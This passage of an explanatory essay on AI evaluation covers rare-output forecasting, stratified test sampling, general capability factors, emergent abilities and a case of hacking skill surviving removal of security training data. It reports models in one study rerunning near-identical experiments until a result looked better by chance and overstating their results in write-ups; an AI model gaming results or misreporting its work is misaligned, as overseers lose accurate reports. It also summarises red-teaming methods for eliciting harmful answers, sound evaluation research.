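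Li, Xin and colleagues chose *t* = 100 partly because the estimates levelled off at around 80. But the smoothed formula makes estimates level off whatever the data, so this is not evidence that the models had little left to name. With the setting that worked best for most models, each item that appeared once adds about 7.7 to the prediction when *t* is 100, and never more than 8 however large *t* is.

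### Why hand-picked tests need another method

Good–Turing and KnowSum both depend on how often things recur in random draws, but in a hand-picked test, the test-maker decides how often they recur. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so no occupation appears exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would therefore be zero, although GDPval leaves out hundreds of occupations. If a test instead had one task for every occupation in the economy, each occupation would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%, although no occupation was missing.

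Another problem with KnowSum is that it counts things a model can list. Naming a disease doesn't show that a model can diagnose it. Testing diagnosis requires a patient's records, which someone has to think of supplying. Li, Xin and colleagues consider even proof techniques too hard to count automatically, because a single proof may combine several.

The Good–Turing estimate works better for a random sample from a log of requests. A developer could label 10,000 randomly chosen conversations by type of task and count the types that appear only once. Dividing that count by 10,000 would estimate the share of the log's conversations that belong to types missing from the sample, provided that a few heavy users did not dominate the sample.

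### Forecasting rare outputs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. An answer that appears once in a million attempts will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 attempts. But if people make a million such requests, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to forecast rare outputs. The method measures each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model responds to it with a particular behaviour. This measure can distinguish a query with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a billion, which a test that records only whether the behaviour occurred cannot do. The highest values in a small sample of queries also help predict what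 a larger sample would include.

The extrapolation uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). For the highest scores, the theory predicts that the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find one that high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

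In an invented example, suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On the straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by three-quarters again. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and 10⁻³·⁴, or roughly one in 2,400, for 100,000.

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

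The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

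All these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The assumption is especially doubtful for specialised work. If the sample contains only novices' questions, its ten highest scores show only how risk grows as more novices ask questions. A specialist's question could score far higher than that trend would suggest.

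Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

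Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these probabilities from fewer answers. They first showed that testing each request once can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely words. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid generating so many, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change by weighting the answers. An answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original gets a weight of one-hundredth.

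This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. With plain sampling, 500 answers, none of them harmful, would show only that the probability was probably below 0.6%. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge that recognises harmful answers correctly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a billion.

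### Testing rare work on purpose

Evaluators can apply the same principle to the choice of tasks. In stratified sampling, they divide the target distribution into groups, called strata, and decide how many tasks to draw from each. They can draw extra tasks from a rare stratum, then weight each stratum by its true share when they average the results. If stratum *h* has a share *W_h* of all work and the model passes a fraction *s_h* of the tasks drawn from it, the estimated average is the sum of *W_h* × *s_h* over all strata.

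Suppose common work has a share of 99% and rare work 1%, and a model's true success rates are 80% and 20%. Its true average is

0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 20% = 79.4%.

Evaluators who can run 1,000 tasks might use 500 from each stratum. The unweighted pass rate would be about 50%, far below the average success rate across all tasks. Weighting each stratum's success rate by its share of all tasks, 0.99 or 0.01, corrects this.

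The cost is a less precise average, because fewer tasks come from the stratum that makes up most of it. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is the square root of the sum of

*W_h*² × *s_h* × (1 − *s_h*) ÷ *n_h*,

where *n_h* is the number of tasks drawn from stratum *h*. The table gives the standard errors for four ways of dividing the 1,000 tasks.

| Common tasks | Rare tasks | Standard error for rare work | Standard error for the average |
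|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 12.6 points | 1.26 points |
| 900 | 100 | 4.0 points | 1.32 points |
| 800 | 200 | 2.8 points | 1.40 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.8 points | 1.77 points |

Moving from 10 rare tasks to 100 makes the estimate for rare work about three times as precise and barely affects the precision of the average. A benchmark meant mainly to measure average performance could therefore include a substantial block of rare work with little loss of precision. An even split between rare and common tasks would make the average only about as precise as 510 tasks in the original proportions would, so almost half the testing effort would be lost for measuring the average.

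Evaluators have to know that a stratum exists before they can sample from it, and identifying neglected strata is a separate problem. They don't need to know a stratum's weight very accurately, at least to estimate the average. If rare work in the example had a share of 2% instead of 1%, the true average would be 78.8%, only 0.6 points lower.

A sample from a large stratum of rare tasks can still miss individual abilities. If the stratum contains 950 kinds of task, 200 randomly chosen tasks will leave at least 750 kinds untested. By the rule of three, showing that a model's success rate is below about 10% on every kind would take 30 straight failures on each, or 28,500 attempts. GDPval used three expert gradings per attempt, each taking more than an hour. At that rate, grading one model's attempts would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. Evaluators worried about one particular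 task can get the same assurance for it from 30 attempts, even if it has almost no weight in the average.

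## Does success on common tasks predict success on rare ones?

Evaluators can't run the tens of thousands of attempts needed to check every rare task, but they may not have to. If a model's abilities rise together, its results on a few hundred common tasks could predict its results on the rest, and gaps in coverage would do little harm. This is the main reply to concerns about coverage, and good evidence supports it. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common.

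### From a table of scores to a general factor

A general factor is a single underlying quantity that explains most of the differences between models. To look for one, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that benchmarks with widely scattered scores don't dominate. They then find the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of scores vary most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variation. This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second does the same with the variation left over from the first, and so on. Psychologists have used related methods on people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence lies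 behind the results of different mental tests.

How much a first component explains depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. With *k* benchmarks and the same correlation *r* between every pair, its share of the total variation is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*.

For ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.7, this gives 73%. With many more benchmarks, the share approaches *r* itself.

Epoch AI found median correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between pairs of benchmarks, whether or not both were in the same category. If every pair were that strongly correlated, a general factor would account for roughly 70% to 80% of the variation in scores. This is only an approximation, because actual correlations vary from pair to pair.

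The group combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the index captures about 81% of the variation on the median benchmark but only about 21% on the one with the lowest correlation. These figures are slightly inflated because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

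Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the first component. It compares the size of each component with those in random tables of the same shape, and finds one large component, a borderline second and no others that stand out from noise. Models that score high on the second component tend to be good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because this profile resembled that of Anthropic's Claude models.

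Specialised abilities may still exist, because a component stands out only when several benchmarks share it. In a table of ten rescaled benchmarks, the total variation is ten units, and the average component of a random table has a size of one. Suppose one of the ten perfectly measures a rare skill that is unrelated to the other nine. It produces a component of exactly one unit, which the comparison with random tables would not distinguish from noise.

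The number of factors a study finds also depends on which tests it includes. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. The blog argues that such studies need tests that span all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to build such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. The available benchmarks lean heavily towards programming and other work that is easy to grade, so a general factor found in them mostly shows that abilities rise together within the kinds of work people chose to test.

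### A correlation does not fix the level

Strongly correlated benchmarks rank models in a similar order, but a model's scores on them can still be very different. The rescaling step removes differences in average score between benchmarks, because it sets each benchmark's average to zero whether nearly every model fails it or nearly every model passes it.

The curves behind the ECI make the problem easy to see. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, which in its simplest form gives an expected score of

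1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. Take a model at 150 and two invented tasks, both with *a* = 0.2. If one task has a difficulty of 140, the model should score about 88% on it. If the other has a difficulty of 160, it should score about 12%. Both tasks rank all models in the same order and both fit the general factor perfectly.

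Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of the benchmarks. If nobody has tested models on a rare expert task, there are no results from which to infer its difficulty. The general factor can still help predict which of two models will do better on the task, but not whether either is good enough to be useful or dangerous.

Models can also all improve overall while sharing a weakness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models in ten cognitive domains with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Models of that period were strong in domains that depend on knowledge but still had serious deficits in storing long-term memories. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models in the title lead the ECI, but none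 of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Even the ranking is less certain than the correlations suggest. Epoch AI warns that these correlations look higher when the models come from widely separated years, because such models differ on almost any task. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same year, but this year's models are better at both than those of three years ago, by four times the standard deviation within a year. A researcher who pools equal numbers of models from the two years will find a correlation of 0.8. That correlation supports a forecast that future models will improve at both skills, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two current models for a specialised job.

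The index can also understate a model's abilities. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even though it is very capable in its own domain.

A few results on the rare task itself would make predictions much better, though someone would first have to build a test for it. Suppose a model with an ECI of 140 scores 20% on a new task, and the curve has a typical steepness of, say, *a* = 0.1. The task's difficulty is then about 154, and a model with an ECI of 155 should score about 53%. One test of one older model is therefore enough for a usable forecast, provided that the assumed steepness is right.

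Another way to estimate a task's difficulty is to rate how much it demands of each ability, such as reasoning or subject knowledge. In ADeLe, the method behind the technical blog, evaluators compare these ratings with the levels a model has reached on other tasks. This should work well for tasks that combine familiar demands in unusual ways. It is less promising when the difficulty lies in something that none of the scales describe, such as knowing how one plant's ageing control system behaves when it overheats.

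### A test across thousands of ordinary tasks

Broad studies of real work avoid some of these problems because they measure levels of success directly. The largest, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026), examines whether AI improves in abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks or gradually across most tasks at once.

The study covered 6,648 O\*NET tasks, with up to two worked-out examples of each, 12,078 in total. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, with instructions to answer in at most 700 words. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9 on how a manager would view them, giving more than 60,000 ratings. A 7 means that the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 that it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. Across all models and examples, 60% of answers scored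 at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

The table shows success rates, meaning the share of answers rated 7 or higher, for eight of the 22 job families.

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
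| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 3,750 | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Legal work and installation are the two extremes of the full list. The overall rate of 60% is within about ten percentage points of every family's rate, which strongly supports the idea that a sample from one part of the economy can represent others.

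Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks and, with a few exceptions, across job families. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. If the trend continued, models would reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

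However, the tasks went through several filters, and each favours ordinary work. GPT-4 first screened O\*NET and kept only tasks on which it predicted a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so a model helped choose the tasks on which models would be tested. If GPT-4 predicted a smaller saving for work in an obscure speciality, that work never reached the raters. The filters also removed purely physical tasks, so the 69.0% for installation and repair covers only the parts of the job that can be done in text. The final 6,648 tasks are about a third of O\*NET's list.

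As with GDPval, the researchers kept only examples that experienced workers considered representative, and each had to contain all the information needed to complete it.

The averages also don't show how evenly success is spread across tasks. A 60% success rate could mean that models complete every task three times in five, or that they always complete 60% of the tasks and always fail the rest. The real pattern must be somewhere in between, but the main comparisons are by job family and task length, not by how rare a task is or how few people can do it.

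Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between task length and success does not carry over from one field to another. Success fell noticeably as tasks got longer in personal care, but not measurably in law. In an earlier METR study of software and research tasks, it fell about four times as steeply as in the pooled MIT data. An evaluator who applied the rate of decline from programming to most office work would therefore underestimate how well models do on long tasks.

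### Hacking skill without the hacking data

Training records can offer more direct evidence, because they show whether a model needs to practise a speciality to become good at it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, made such a comparison when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows initial training on large amounts of text.

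Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at attacking software during training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Because anyone would be able to download and modify the model, Moonshot removed both sources and kept the general programming tasks.

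It then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
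| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the security material | 81% |
| Version trained with the security material | 90.5% |

The version with the security material improved on K3 by about 57 points, and the version without it by about 48. Roughly five-sixths of the gain remained after Moonshot removed the two sources it had credited. Either the filter missed a lot of relevant material, or general programming practice teaches most of what a model needs to exploit a known flaw. The second explanation is plausible because programming and exploiting flaws both involve reading unfamiliar code and working out what it will do in unusual conditions.

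This matters to security evaluators because it means a developer can produce a specialised and dangerous ability without aiming for it, and leaving out the obvious training data does not prevent it. Removing that data did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

The result is weaker evidence about specialities in general. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks and had presumably read about computer security in its original training. The hint also spared the model part of an attacker's work. Most importantly, hacking is closely related to programming, the skill that developers train hardest. Laboratory work with pathogens is not closely related to any skill trained that hard, so general training may improve it much less.

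Kimi K3 did well on popular benchmarks but poorly in some specialised areas. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 the model nearly matched leading Western models on those benchmarks but lagged far behind them in cybersecurity and mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and US government testers, found the cybersecurity gap. In the results that TechInformed cites, K3 failed to take control on any of 41 tasks involving V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20.

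Someone who judged K3's hacking ability by its scores on popular tests would have overestimated it. A few months later, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long programming jobs, up from K3's 55.95%. Anyone judging by that modest gain would have underestimated the improvement in hacking, where the score rose from 33.3% to 81%. Points on different tests are not equivalent, and both results come from Moonshot. Still, the two skills did not improve at the same rate, although they are closely related and the same training improved both.

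### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI research is a specialised task that many developers want to automate. Two tests published in October 2026 gave very different impressions of how well models do it.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept them unpublished so that models could not have seen them. The model under test decided what to try, and a separate coding agent carried out the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one powerful GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

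The score compares how much computing the expert and the model each need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain quality and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. It refused one of the eight problems, but the experts' standard on the other seven gave almost the same figure.

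*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) sets a harder test, InnovationEval, in which a model had to devise a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. The researchers' method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

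Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain when adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have developed it by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how novel and successful the results were.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human solutions did either: 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a part. TasteVal therefore shows a model beating experts at a contest that didn't require either side to invent anything, whereas InnovationEval tested only invention.

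TasteVal also gives a clear score after each experiment, whereas much expert work offers no reliable score along the way. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

InnovationEval is also thin evidence, because it used a single method as the target and no human expert attempted the task under the same conditions. The target was a published success, and other researchers will have tried ideas that failed and went unpublished. Most competent researchers with 3,000 hours of processor time might have missed the target too. Inventing the method was not the only obstacle, since newer models that were probably trained on the paper describing it still did not fully match the paper's results. The headline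 results also come from different models, so they do not show one model succeeding at one skill and failing at the other.

Fable 5 has been tested on a related skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' research proposals with the papers that scientists went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

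Models are better at some parts of a researcher's job than others, even when those parts look similar from outside. Even within TasteVal, a model's multiplier often varied by orders of magnitude between problems, so an average of 2.3 over a few problems is a poor guide to the next one. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

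Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the multipliers against the ECI, which directly tests whether general ability predicts skill at choosing experiments. Among models released before GPT-5.2, in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so a ten-point rise now goes with a 4.5-fold improvement, up from 1.6-fold. With a separate line for each period, the index fits the data very well in hindsight, but an evaluator who relied on the first line in late 2025 would have forecast far too little improvement. The break depends partly on the measure. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of how much computing they used, shows no significant break and has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

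## Can a specialised ability appear without moving the scores?

A general index that missed a speed-up in choosing experiments was at least rising at the time. A rare ability could also arrive while a model's overall score hardly changes. The argument that this can happen has four premises:

1. Models acquire many separate skills.
2. They usually acquire rare skills later than common ones.
3. They may acquire each skill quickly.
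4. An average over many tasks barely registers one rare skill.

If all four premises are true, a developer could compare two versions of a model, see almost the same score and not notice that the newer one can do something dangerous. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss, a measure of how wrong these predictions are on average, falls smoothly as developers make models larger and train them on more text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how such a smooth curve could consist of sudden changes. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a unit or not. Models learn the most frequently used units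 first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the unit at rank *k* comes into use in proportion to

1 ÷ *k*^(1 + *α*),

where *α* is a positive number. A model that has learned the first *n* units does worse than it could only when the text calls for a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later units gives a total roughly proportional to 1 ÷ *n*^*α*. The loss therefore falls smoothly as *n* grows, although each unit arrives all at once. If every unit takes the same number of examples to learn, one that is nine times rarer needs about nine times as much text.

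Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show this happening. It has 500 subtasks, some of which appear far more often than others. Each subtask is to work out whether the sum of three particular binary digits is odd or even. Small neural networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The error on each subtask stayed high and then dropped suddenly, while the average error across all 500 fell smoothly.

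The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, the error on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it dropped at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several units at once. They also accept that learning may simply be gradual, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

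Later work has found more of these hidden jumps, at least in small models. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) describes a model trained to add three-digit numbers. The researchers tracked the loss on each example and grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time. These groups corresponded to digit positions. When the researchers also split the loss by the direction in which the model's parameters were changing, they could see the model learn to carry.

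Some direct evidence also supports the premise that rare skills come later. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last part of a small language model and retrained it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, 80 times per mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the 80 versions could not even answer in the required format. With 10%, only some could, and above 20%, all of them could.

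But a skill that almost nobody uses at work may come early if a developer trains for it. Skills also depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. It proposes an alternative in which models learn skills one after another at a steady pace, so rare skills arrive sooner than their frequency would suggest.

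### Sudden abilities or sudden scores?

Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether individual abilities really arrive quickly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares predicting an individual ability to predicting a day's weather, which is harder than predicting a season's average. Its examples include three-digit addition by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

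Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the suggested design change, mainly because it was much larger.

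Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring creates the jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens, the chance that the whole answer is right is about

*p*^*L*.

The table shows what happens to an answer with ten steps as the model gets steadily better at each step.

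| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Gradual improvement in the steps of a task looks like a sudden leap when only perfect answers count. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The jumps in GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit. With strict scoring but many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that some apparent jumps arose because early studies plotted only a few models of widely different sizes. With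 more models in between, these jumps became steep but smooth curves.

The scoring method does not explain every sudden jump in ability. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting points. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer numbers and models that had not, even when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The chance of a model ending up in the successful cluster changed gradually with size. The average over many training runs can therefore change smoothly with size while results from single runs jump, and developers normally train a large model only once.

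Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside Pythia models for the cause of abrupt learning. They tested ten versions of each model size on simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some small versions never learned this skill, and the others learned it at widely varying points in training. At the two largest sizes, all ten versions learned it. Each gain coincided with a change in which earlier words the model attended to. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the same model from slightly earlier in training, it gained most of the ability too. The largest model tested had only 410 million parameters, so the results show that abrupt learning is possible but not how common it is in today's leading models.

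The dispute matters less when the real task is all or nothing. Software that exploits a flaw either takes control of the machine or fails, and nine correct steps out of ten may achieve nothing. In the table, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% increases the chance of completing all ten steps from 11% to 60%. An attacker would experience this as a sudden gain even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about its cause. The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, so it can understate the chances of an AI agent that notices a mistake and tries again.

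If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, evaluators who score each step of a task can see a model approaching success long before it succeeds. But they can do this only if they already have a test for that ability.

### Forecasting a gain

Forecasts of larger models' performance based on smaller models often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. On the others, results were noisy, got worse with scale, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

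van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have since found a way to forecast from models that score close to zero. They make each problem easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, and vary how much they reveal. Even weak models then solve some problems, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, the method fits the curve

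1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)),

where *C* measures the model's size or training, *H* is the amount of help, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that the researchers estimate from the small models. Setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for a larger model working without help.

Giving the models hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests. In one experiment, the hints came from a stronger model that could see the solutions. The researchers forecast a large model's score on school mathematics problems using small models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. Their forecast was within three points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same small models was off by 13. The main results leave out cases in which every model scored zero without hints, so they are weaker evidence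 that the method would correctly forecast continued failure.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead used a warning sign inside the model. In 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, one internal change reliably came before the ability to continue repeated patterns. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would gain the ability, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the gain. But in an artificial language that made the same change useful for another purpose, the sign gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not develop the ability. A stricter rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

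To use either method, someone must name the ability in advance. Hints require a set of problems with reference solutions or a stronger model, and Howe's approach requires an understanding of how the ability works inside the model. Evaluators could use these methods to get warning of a known danger, such as a particular type of cyberattack, but not of a specialised ability that nobody had listed.

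### What an average registers

Suppose that all work draws on 10,000 skills, each used in proportion to 1 ÷ its rank. The most common skill then accounts for about 10% of all use and the first 1,000 for 76%. A test drawn in proportion to use would register new skills very unevenly:

| 100 skills newly mastered | Gain in the weighted average | Expected tasks in a test of 1,320 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 to 100 | 53 points | 700 |
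| Ranks 1,001 to 1,100 | 0.97 points | 13 |
| Ranks 9,001 to 9,100 | 0.11 points | 1.5 |

These figures come from adding up 1 ÷ rank for the 100 skills and dividing by the same sum for all 10,000, which is about 9.79. For the 100 skills starting at rank 9,001, this gives 0.01105 ÷ 9.79, or 0.11%, so a single skill at that rank adds about a thousandth of a percentage point. By comparison, if a model's true score is 76%, random sampling of tasks gives its score on 1,320 tasks a standard error of about 1.2 points. Giving two models the same tasks removes some of this noise, but it cannot reveal a gain on skills the test does not include.

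The choice of 1 ÷ rank is reasonable but uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss falls as Pythia models get larger, and their results imply an exponent on rank of about 1.08 rather than 1, which would shrink the two smaller gains to about 0.8 and 0.07 points. A separate estimate, based on groups of similar predictions, was 1.24, but with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

The example also shows a tension between two of the premises. If models always learned skills in exact order of rank, the average score would be very informative. A model that scored 76% would have mastered the first 1,000 skills, and one that scored 99% would have mastered about 9,000. A model's score would therefore rise by more than 20 points between rank 1,000 and rank 9,001. That rise would give plenty of warning that rare skills were coming, but it would not identify them.

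A hidden gain is therefore most likely when a model scores near the top of the scale or when it learns a rare skill out of order because of targeted training, helpful prerequisites or chance. Near the top, a one-point error in the score corresponds to more than 900 skills, compared with about 100 at a score of 76%. The MIT study found gradual gains across thousands of ordinary tasks, but this does not rule out either situation, because averages over many tasks would look gradual in both.

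### More combinations than any test can hold

Real work often combines skills, and the number of possible combinations grows fast as more skills are combined. A set of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 pairs, 41 billion groups of four and 8 trillion groups of five. Even a test with a million tasks could include only a tiny fraction of the groups of four.

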